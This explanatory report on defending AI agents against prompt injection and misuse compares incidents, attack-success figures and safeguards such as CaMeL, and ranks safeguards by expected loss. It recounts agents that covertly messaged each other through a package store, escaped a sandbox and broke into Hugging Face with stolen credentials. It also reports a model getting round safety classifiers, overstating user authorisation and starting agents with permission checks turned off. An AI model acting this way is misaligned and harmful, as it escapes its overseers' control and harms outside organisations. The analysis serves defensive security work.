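Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But hacking was the task, so running classifiers that block it would have defeated the purpose of the test. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

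Some tasks can't be done in isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. If an agent needs the internet, the network could instead restrict it to a list of approved addresses.

### OpenAI's agents and the improvised message board

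In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident, which prompted Anthropic's review, is the clearest case of harm that spread through messages between agents. It was another failure without an attacker. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

The trouble began with tasks that the agents apparently couldn't do. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that made no progress started looking for ways to cheat.

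Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but it could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store. Many test runs used the same Artifactory login. In earlier training runs in May, agents had discovered that they could leave notes there for other agents without any hacking. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month.

OpenAI had several chances to act. On 26 June agents used a flaw in the store to gain administrator access. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the responders traced the activity to agents using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. After the store broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and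 removed the shared login from new work. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The next day agents found another way to leave messages, in the names of folders in the store. One agent then exploited a new flaw to reach the internet. Another found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for others to use. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to one group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

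METR, which evaluates AI models independently, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

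One agent's discovery can quickly become a problem for the whole system. A credential that one agent stole was soon available to agents in separate tests. One of those agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

A safeguard on official messages between agents would have missed all of this. The natural place for such a check is the tool OpenAI provides for agents to work together, but these agents communicated through a package store. In an ordinary company, the equivalent might be a shared folder or a customer record that several agents can edit. A company that checks only the formal handover from its accounts assistant to its payments agent could overlook a note that one leaves for the other in the supplier database.

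Separate logins would not have been enough either. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July, and the agents started again within days. The store wasn't designed to keep its users apart, and METR points out that creating the folders required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

The earliest effective safeguard would probably have been to give each test its own read-only copy of the approved packages, with no internet connection. This would have removed both the shared space and the main route out. Separate copies are less convenient than a shared store that fetches packages on demand, and OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

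OpenAI's next opportunity to prevent the July intrusion was to stop the test on 27 June, but that might not have been enough, because the intrusion relied on a different flaw and on later tests. A pause would have prevented it only if OpenAI had also closed off the message board before starting again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its importance, so the alert reached people who could stop the test but not everyone who could have judged the danger.

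OpenAI reports that its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on the high-risk tasks as unsafe. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had switched these filters off because they would have interfered with the test.

### The seven cases side by side

In the table, the last column covers only filters on what a user types and on the agent's final reply.

| Case | Entry point | Authority | Harm | Earliest effective safeguard | Could a filter on user messages or replies have mattered? |
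|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 (real attack; the agent's part is probable) | Issue title that started the agent automatically | Running commands; indirect route to publishing credentials | Unauthorised release, about 4,000 downloads, low impact | No command or editing tools for the agent | No |
| EchoLeak, 2025 (demonstration) | Outside email that the assistant retrieved | Reading mail, files and chats; replies that could load images | None known; confidential data could have leaked | No automatic loading from links the model writes | Yes, on replies, but researchers got around the existing one |
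| ServiceNow, 2025 (demonstration) | Planted text in a record, then a handover to a second agent | The permissions of the more privileged colleague | None known; records could have been read or changed | Separation of low-risk and powerful agents | No |
| Amazon Q, 2025 (real attack) | Code added to the agent's own software | Running commands and using cloud credentials without confirmation | None known, because the code failed | Narrow token in the build system | Possibly, on user messages |
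| Replit, 2025 (no attacker) | The agent's own error | Changing the live database | Database deleted, later recovered | Separate working and live databases | No |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 (no attacker) | Wrong network settings and an instruction to hack | Open internet and hacking tools | Break-ins at several organisations; stolen and deleted data | Network isolation, tested before the run | Yes, but it would have blocked the test too |
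| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 (no attacker) | Tasks that agents couldn't solve, then messages between agents | Shared package store with a route to the internet | Break-in at Hugging Face; stolen credentials and code | Separate offline package store for each test | Yes, but it would have blocked the test too |

A filter on user messages or replies could thus have mattered in four of the seven cases. Amazon's was the only case in which it would have looked for a hostile instruction where a user's typed request normally goes, which is the job a "filters first" order gives it. In the EchoLeak case, the data left through the reply, and a check on replies was already in place. Neither kind of filter had anything useful to inspect at Cline, ServiceNow or Replit.

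Authority limits also failed in three of the seven cases, even though the organisations had set or intended roughly the right kind of limit. Anthropic mistakenly believed its test machines were offline, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox through unknown flaws, and Cline's restricted token left a route open through the cache. Each organisation still needed someone to test the limit from the agent's position, including indirect routes, before the agent ran unattended.

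## What controlled tests show about each kind of safeguard

Unlike incident reports, controlled tests can show what difference a safeguard makes, because researchers run the same attacks on the same agent with the safeguard on and off. A company choosing between filters, authority limits and approval steps needs to know how far each one reduces successful attacks, how much useful work it prevents, and whether the benefit lasts once attackers adapt. AI developers now publish detailed attack figures for filters, but much less about the useful work lost.

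### What filters and training achieve

Developers reduce prompt injection mainly by training the model to ignore instructions that arrive in content and by adding filters that inspect the content before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filters, called probes, read the result of each tool call and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success with and without added safeguards. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

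| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Broken scenarios, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
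| Web browsing, 10 attempts per scenario | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes cut attackers' success rate per attempt by about 78%, but against the stronger attacker they protected only two of the 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore help a company that expects a few crude attempts much more than one facing a persistent attacker.

The coding tests are deliberately hard. The attacker is an automated tool from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. Real attackers rarely know a company's set-up so well, and hundreds of attempts would make them easier to detect.

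In the browsing test, the safeguards included a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. No attacks succeeded, which is encouraging, but the attacks came from earlier tests against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to the new safeguards. VentureBeat reports a similar drop in successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%. In the screen-control test, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded with or without probes, too few to measure any benefit from the probes.

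A filter's benefit also depends on the model it protects. When Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering, the probes reduced the stronger coding attacker's success rate against it from 19.47% to 15.76%. That is a reduction of about a fifth, compared with more than three-quarters for Fable 5.1. A company therefore can't assume that a filter that worked well with one model will work as well with the next.

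Training can also make a large difference. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack on an email task succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against the newer Gemini 2.5.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark gives a more recent comparison between developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Most of the other developers' models had rates between 24% and 53%. If these results carry over to ordinary use, a company might gain more by changing its model than by adding a filter.

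The comparison has limitations. Anthropic published these results about its own product. The Claude models ran without filters specific to prompt injection, while other developers' models may have had them. Anthropic also left out models that participants had attacked in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Someone who looked only at the better average results could therefore miss a new weakness.

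OpenAI's figures show why it matters where hostile text arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The attacks were different, so the roughly 75-fold gap can't be attributed to the route alone. Still, a filter on typed messages would protect against direct attacks, which this model already resisted better.

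As SecurityBrief UK reports, Google found that published defences worked well against basic attacks but less well against attackers who adapted.

### When one filter undermines another

Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Coding tasks often resemble hacking, so in the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

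With the stronger attacker, every successful attack also went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to one. A safeguard against one kind of misuse therefore appears to have weakened protection against another.

But the comparison doesn't test the two models fairly, because the classifier chose which requests went to each. The attacker had also practised on earlier Claude models, so it may have been better prepared for Opus 4.8. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which used a fixed set of attacks, the success rates were nearly identical with the switch (0.06%) and without it (0.07%). Safeguards should be tested in the combination that will run, since separate tests could miss such an interaction.

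### How repeated attempts change the odds

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of a break-in. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a filter removes four-fifths of the successes, *p* falls to 0.2% and the chance over 100 attempts drops to about 18%. Over 1,000 attempts, however, it rises to about 86%.

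Real attempts are rarely independent. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100, so assuming independence overstates the risk slightly at ten attempts and greatly at 100.

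One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of a company's tasks are impossible to attack, and each attempt on the others has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is still 1%. But 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task have about a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% if every task had a 1% success rate, because repeated attempts don't help on the impossible half. Similar attempts can also fail for the same reason.

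Attackers who learn from their failures may do much better on their fiftieth attempt than on their first, so a calculation based on the first would underestimate the danger. But a company can lower the odds of success during an attack, for example by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails.

Successful attacks can also come in clusters. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them. If a thousand companies use the same model with the same filter, an email that gets past one filter may get past most of them. An average success rate of 1% could then come from one email in 100 that works at nearly every company while the rest fail.

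A developer's results can also depend on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment always failed, even over 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Seven months later, the pattern was reversed, and Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable in coding than in screen control. The model was different, and Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for coding. A company that had decided in February that coding agents needed little protection would have had to reconsider.

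### The cost of false alarms

Anthropic's prompt-injection results don't include how much harmless work its probes interrupt. Even a small false-alarm rate could matter, because an agent may need many tool calls to finish one job. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tool results, and its errors were independent, a job with 20 such results would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

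How much an alarm disrupts the work depends on what the system does next. If the filter removes one suspicious paragraph, the accounts assistant may still be able to answer the supplier, but if it stops the whole run, a clerk has to take over. Anthropic's hacking classifier passes the job to an older model, so the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Anthropic acknowledges that this classifier blocks some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, including about half of its coding runs, switched to the older model. All of these runs contained attacks, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. A company can measure its own rate by running the filter on last month's genuine email before letting it block anything.

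### Tracking where data came from

The simplest limits on an agent's authority, such as a list of approved suppliers, work without any record of where data came from. More complex designs let the agent use information from strangers but prevent that information from authorising an action.

CaMeL is a well-known design of this kind, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It separates planning from reading. In the accounts department, it could work as follows:

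1. A planning model receives only the company's trusted instruction, such as "answer the supplier's question and pay any approved invoice that is overdue". It doesn't see the email. It writes a short program that lists the steps: open the email, find the invoice number, look up the invoice, and pay the account on the supplier's record if a manager has approved it.
2. Ordinary software runs this program one step at a time and makes the tool calls.
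3. When a step requires somebody to understand the email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools. It can only return the requested item, in this case an invoice number.
4. The software attaches a label to each piece of data that records where it came from and who may see it. If the program combines two pieces, the result carries the labels of both.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's rules. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers from the supplier database. If a call breaks a rule, the software refuses it or asks a person.

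Suppose the email is a forged request for the assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The second model may well treat it as genuine, but it has no tool for changing them, and the program has no step that does so. If the company had included such a step because suppliers sometimes change banks, the new account number would be labeled "outside email", and a rule could require a clerk to confirm it.

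CaMeL stops an email from determining the agent's actions, but the attacker still controls some of the data and can falsify it. A forged email could give the number of a different genuine invoice, and the assistant might then discuss the wrong one with the supplier. The second model could also return a false summary, which might mislead whoever reads it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and chat, with attacks hidden in the data. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also typically needed nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine much of a model's running cost.

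CaMeL's "provable" security applies to its rules and the software that enforces them. If no rule covers bank details, CaMeL won't stop a program step from changing them. The protection should otherwise hold against attackers who adapt, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. An attacker would have to find a gap in the rules, a wrongly labelled source or a flaw in the software, so trying 200 versions of the same trick is much less useful than it is against a filter.

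The software that enforces an authority limit sometimes has flaws. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. To test an authority limit, testers look for such gaps in the software rather than for every way to word an instruction.

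CaMeL works best when the steps are known before the agent reads anything. It handles an instruction like "Do whatever this email asks" poorly, because the planning model can't read the email. The accounts department could divide its post into a few familiar types, such as payment queries and requests for a contract, and write a plan for each. Anything else would go to a clerk. The assistant would be less useful, but mostly in the unusual cases where a person is most needed.

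Microsoft's FIDES uses a related approach. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a deterministic way to prevent indirect prompt injection by controlling how information flows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that FIDES labels data by how far the agent can trust it and who may see it.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes. It stores untrusted results where the planning model can pass them on without reading them. If the model has to read them, its context also becomes untrusted, and the rules can block sensitive tools from then on. The accounts assistant might keep its access to payments if it forwards an email to a clerk unread, but lose it after reading the email. Costa and colleagues found on AgentDojo that hiding data this way let an agent complete a wider range of tasks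 securely.

The scores for these designs and for Anthropic's probes come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Comparing how the safeguards fail is more informative. A filter lets through some hostile instructions, and a larger fraction when the attacker is better. A correct rule about payments blocks every payment it covers but has no effect on actions it doesn't cover.

### Approval steps in tests

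The approval step with the clearest figures in Anthropic's tests is automatic. Auto mode, the default permission setting in the coding tool Claude Code, combines the probes with a classifier that can refuse a tool call. This combination stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 in the browsing test. Anthropic tested the two parts together, so the result doesn't show how much the classifier contributed.

Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both parts independently, since one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. The arrangement is sensible, but the two parts may share weaknesses. If each misses one attack in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their errors are unrelated, but as many as one in ten could when the same tricks fool both.

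A human approver may do better, but only with accurate information. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which participants attacked agents through external content such as emails, documents and code repositories. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) explains that attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

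Such an attack could defeat an approval request that relies on the agent's summary, so the request should show account numbers from the payment system's records. This would not ensure that people keep reading the requests carefully after seeing many of them.

Approval also fails if the agent can get around it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. They still show why the payment system should enforce approval itself instead of relying on the agent making the payment.

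How much a safeguard reduces an agent's useful work depends mainly on how often the agent has to stop. A clerk who must approve every reply is doing much of the assistant's job, but might see only a handful of requests a week if just changes of bank details need approval. Rules based on the source of data can reduce these stops by letting routine payments through and sending only the unusual ones to a person.

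### Do models trust other agents too much?

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would install and run malware when the instruction came from a direct prompt, a document they retrieved, or another agent. The researchers later revised their results substantially.

| Route | Models compromised, first version | Models compromised, revised version |
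|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 41.2% (7 of 17) | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% (9 of 17) | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| Request from another agent | 82.4% (14 of 17) | 100% (18 of 18) |

The first version strongly supported the idea that models trust other agents more than they trust users, because twice as many models failed when the request came from an agent as when it came in a direct prompt. In the revised version, the difference is one model. The revised figures are better evidence that the models were vulnerable on every route than that messages between agents are a special problem.

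The revised result still matters for the accounts department because, if another agent can persuade every model, the department can't rely on the payments agent to refuse a bad request from the accounts assistant. But the percentages are only the share of models that an attacker could compromise, so a model that failed once would count the same as one that failed every time.

The models also date from 2025, and newer ones resist some injections far better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks through tools never succeeded against Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. But Fable 5.1 might still follow the same instruction if it came from another agent. Training a model to distrust web pages might not teach it to distrust other agents, especially if its job requires it to accept most of their requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests of model behaviour have only limited coverage of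 situations with several agents.

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An example would be a message from the accounts assistant to the payments agent that reads, "The clerk has already approved this payment." The payments agent's software could check the company's records for the approval, so that the model wouldn't have to decide whether to believe the message.

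Designs such as CaMeL could also help with handovers if the labels stay attached to the data. The payments agent's rules could then block a transfer to an account number labelled "outside email", even when the request comes from the accounts assistant. The optional provenance records in the *Agent Control Standard* draft could carry such labels.

### Agents that start from an incoming email

A public challenge came close to testing an autonomous trigger. Willison reports that participants emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. The agent's instructions prohibited disclosing credentials, changing its own files, running commands or sending data out because of something in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. However, the attack cost the organiser about $500 in model use, and Google suspended the account because so many emails arrived.

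This is a good result for email agents, and better than many people would have predicted. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 6,000 would make a success rate above about 0.05% unlikely. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, though the true rate could be far lower.

The challenge was easier for the agent than the accounts assistant's job would be. The agent had a clear rule never to act on an email in certain ways, and it could follow that rule by doing very little. The accounts assistant has to look up invoices and arrange payments in response to what suppliers write. Opus 4.6 also did much worse when it controlled a computer through its screen (the 78.6% rate above). Willison still advises against production systems in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

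The challenge doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger. To do that, a researcher could send the same hostile email to two copies of the accounts assistant with the same tools. One copy would start automatically, and a clerk would ask the other to deal with the morning's post. A specific request might help the model identify changing bank details as outside the job, though a vague one might make no difference. The larger effect may come afterwards, because a clerk who is waiting for an answer is more likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

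### What laboratory tests leave out

A test result applies to the particular attacks, tools and permissions tested. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real company. The accounts assistant may have a payment tool that no developer has tested. It may also read scanned invoices, old contracts and its own notes, any of which could contain an instruction in an unfamiliar form.

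A success rate also does not measure the size of the damage. In Anthropic's browsing test, all the successful attacks were in scenarios that the company judged low-severity. A much lower success rate could be ruinous if each success were a fraudulent payment.

Fixed collections of attacks become less informative as developers learn to defend against them. Anthropic warns that such collections can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. Tests can also contain mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed Claude models to reason before answering. Anthropic corrected the settings in the Fable 5.1 results, but companies may have relied on the earlier results.

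Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge found signs in 43% of the audit's transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit tested general behaviour, not prompt injection, and cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

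If a model is more careful during tests than in real use, its published success rates are too optimistic. Limits on an agent's authority are less exposed to this problem, because a tool the agent doesn't have is missing in both settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

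Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its figures for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced the next version ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company would need to retest its filters each time its provider upgraded the model. Its rule about which accounts the assistant may pay would need retesting mainly when somebody changed the payment system or the assistant's access to it.

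## How to work out an order from expected losses

Test results show how often a safeguard fails, but a company also needs to know how much it could lose and what each safeguard costs. With all three, it can choose the safeguard that removes the most expected loss per unit of cost, recalculate the remaining loss, and choose the next one the same way.

### The rule

Expected loss is how often something goes wrong multiplied by what it costs each time. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives a formula for an agent's expected yearly loss:

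*L* = *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × *l*

Here *N* is the number of actions a year, *q* the share of them that are unsafe attempts, *d* the share of those attempts that a safeguard stops in time, and *l* the loss from each one that gets through. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 1% of them are unsafe, and each unsafe action costs $200. Without a safeguard, the expected loss is 365,000 × 0.01 × $200, or $730,000 a year.

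A safeguard's score is the total reduction in this loss across all the risks it affects, divided by its cost. A safeguard can reduce the number of losses, as an email filter does by raising *d*, or reduce their size, as a backup does by lowering *l*.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns against adding up losses from scenarios that overlap. If a hostile email misleads one agent, which then misleads another, the company should count the loss under email or under messages between agents, but not both. The paper also includes a term for losses that the safeguards themselves cause, such as when a filter blocks a genuine email from a supplier.

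Recalculating is necessary because safeguards overlap too. Once a company has prevented most of the harm from hostile email, a second safeguard against it can prevent much less.

### The email assistant

Suppose the accounts department's assistant can read and send mail and delete records. To keep the sums short, leave payments out. All the numbers here are invented. The department expects these yearly losses, which total 120:

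- **Misuse by users:** 10
- **Hostile mail that makes the assistant send something outside the company:** 60
- **A message from another agent that does the same:** 20
- **Mistaken deletion:** 30

It is considering four safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on user messages | 80% of misuse by users | 1 |
| Filter on incoming mail | 50% of the loss from hostile mail | 2 |
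| Limit on recipients | 90% of the loss from hostile mail and from other agents' messages | 4 |
| Recoverable deletion | 90% of the loss from mistaken deletion | 2 |

The recipient limit removes 90% of a combined loss of 80 (60 + 20), which is 72, at a cost of 4. That is 18 per unit of cost, the best score at the start. It leaves 6 of the loss from hostile mail, so the mail filter's benefit drops from 30 to 3. The next table shows the calculation repeated after each choice.

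| Step | Recipient limit | Recoverable deletion | Mail filter | User-message filter | Choice | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 ÷ 4 = 18 | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | Recipient limit | 48 |
| 2 | Installed | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | Recoverable deletion | 21 |
| 3 | Installed | Installed | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | User-message filter | 13 |
| 4 | Installed | Installed | 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 | Installed | Mail filter | 10 |

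Without the recalculation, the mail filter would have come second, because it scored 15 at the start. It may not even be worth installing. If blocking genuine email cost the department 4 a year, the filter would do more harm than the 3 it prevents.

Once all four safeguards are in place, the loss is 10 whatever their order, so the order matters only while the department is still building them. Suppose each unit of cost is a month's work for one engineer. Over the nine months of building, the department would expect to lose about 52 with the order in the table, and about 62 if it installed the two filters first, then the recipient limit and then recoverable deletion.

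### When the quick wins come first

Now suppose the recipient limit costs 10 instead of 4. This could easily happen if the supplier records are unreliable and somebody has to check thousands of addresses before the assistant can use them.

| Step | Recipient limit | Recoverable deletion | Mail filter | User-message filter | Choice | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 ÷ 10 = 7.2 | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 | 30 ÷ 2 = 15 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | Mail filter | 90 |
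| 2 | 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 | 27 ÷ 2 = 13.5 | Installed | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | Recoverable deletion | 63 |
| 3 | 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 | Installed | Installed | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | User-message filter | 55 |
| 4 | 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 | Installed | Installed | Installed | Recipient limit | 10 |

The recipient limit is now last, although it still removes more loss than any other safeguard. Building it first would leave the assistant with no other protection for ten months. If each unit of cost is again a month's work, the expected loss during construction is about 86 with the quick wins first, and about 112 with the limit first and the rest in their earlier order.

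So a company can be right to start with quick wins, including a filter. But the filter that comes first here inspects incoming mail, the source of half the expected loss. The filter on user messages is even cheaper, but it does not come first in either case because only a twelfth of the loss comes from users.

### How accurate the numbers have to be

In *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, Léveillé and Jaskolka (2025) object to methods of this kind because companies are unlikely to know the probabilities of attacks or the success rates of safeguards. The objection is serious for agents because incident records are poor and tests of the same type of filter give very different success rates.

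However, a company doesn't need exact numbers if a wide range of them leads to the same choice. In the first example, the recipient limit comes first whenever the loss from hostile mail is between 40 and 180, with the other figures unchanged. The true loss could therefore be nearly a third lower than the department's estimate of 60, or nearly three times as high, without changing where to start.

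The cost of the limit matters more than the expected number of hostile emails. The limit comes first if it costs less than 4.8, third if it costs between 4.8 and about 5.6, and last if it costs more. The department would therefore learn more from asking an engineer to estimate that cost carefully than from debating how many emails to expect.

A control's effectiveness can also change as an agent gets busier, particularly if the control is an approval step. In the invented scenario from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they see. At 1,000 cases a day, they see only 60% of the cases and stop about 51% of all unsafe actions. That leaves an expected loss of almost $358,000, above the $300,000 the company is willing to accept. If every case must wait for approval instead, the backlog grows by 400 a day. A recipient limit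 in the mail tool doesn't have this problem, because software applies it to every message.

Expected losses also don't distinguish a steady loss from a rare disaster. A loss of 60 every year and a 1% yearly chance of losing 6,000 have the same expected value, but only the second might bankrupt the company. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a risk-averse firm would give extra weight to losses that vary widely. The firm could multiply its worst losses by two or three before calculating the scores, or deal with those losses before running the agent at all.

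### When one safeguard depends on another

An inventory of agents removes no loss by itself, so it scores zero and a company following the rule would never choose it. Yet a company can't set permissions for agents it doesn't know about. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* describes the same problem in ordinary security, where a list of the company's computers and software may not count as a defence against any particular attack, but other defences need it to work.

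The solution is to score such safeguards together. Suppose an inventory costs 3 and finds forgotten agents, and narrowing their permissions costs 2 and removes a loss of 60. The pair scores 60 ÷ (3 + 2) = 12. In the first example, the pair would come after the recipient limit and recoverable deletion but ahead of both filters. Once the inventory exists, its cost no longer counts, and narrowing the permissions scores 60 ÷ 2 = 30, so the company should do it immediately.

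A rough inventory should come even earlier, because the company can't estimate its losses without one. It needs records of what its agents do for the same reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an organisation that can't reconstruct its agents' actions can't know what its safeguards are worth.

A company with dozens of safeguards may miss some of these dependencies. Léveillé and Jaskolka formally record when one safeguard "requires" another, and their method generates only combinations that meet those requirements and fit the budget. An analyst rates how well each safeguard protects each asset, on a scale from 0 to 1, and describes the expected attacker and their likely targets. The method recommends the combination that defends best against that attacker. Léveillé and Jaskolka applied the method to a fictional Canadian military system.

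Considering whole combinations also helps under a fixed budget, where choosing one safeguard at a time can miss the best purchase. Suppose the department can spend exactly 10 and the recipient limit costs 10. If it follows the step-by-step rule, it buys the other three safeguards for 5, which removes a loss of 65 but leaves too little for the limit. Buying only the limit would have removed 72. A company with a few candidate safeguards and a strict budget should therefore compare the combinations it can afford.

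*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a ceiling on the whole budget, based on a result by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. Under certain assumptions about how spending lowers the chance of a breach, a company should spend at most about 37% of the expected loss on prevention, and often much less, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the one before. But an authority limit can be all or nothing. If the recipient limit cost 40 and cut an expected yearly loss of 80 by 72, it would be worth buying even though it costs half of the expected loss.

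### A chatbot and a team of coding agents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not prescribe a particular set of safeguards, because the same failure can justify different ones in different companies. The method gives very different orders for two other systems.

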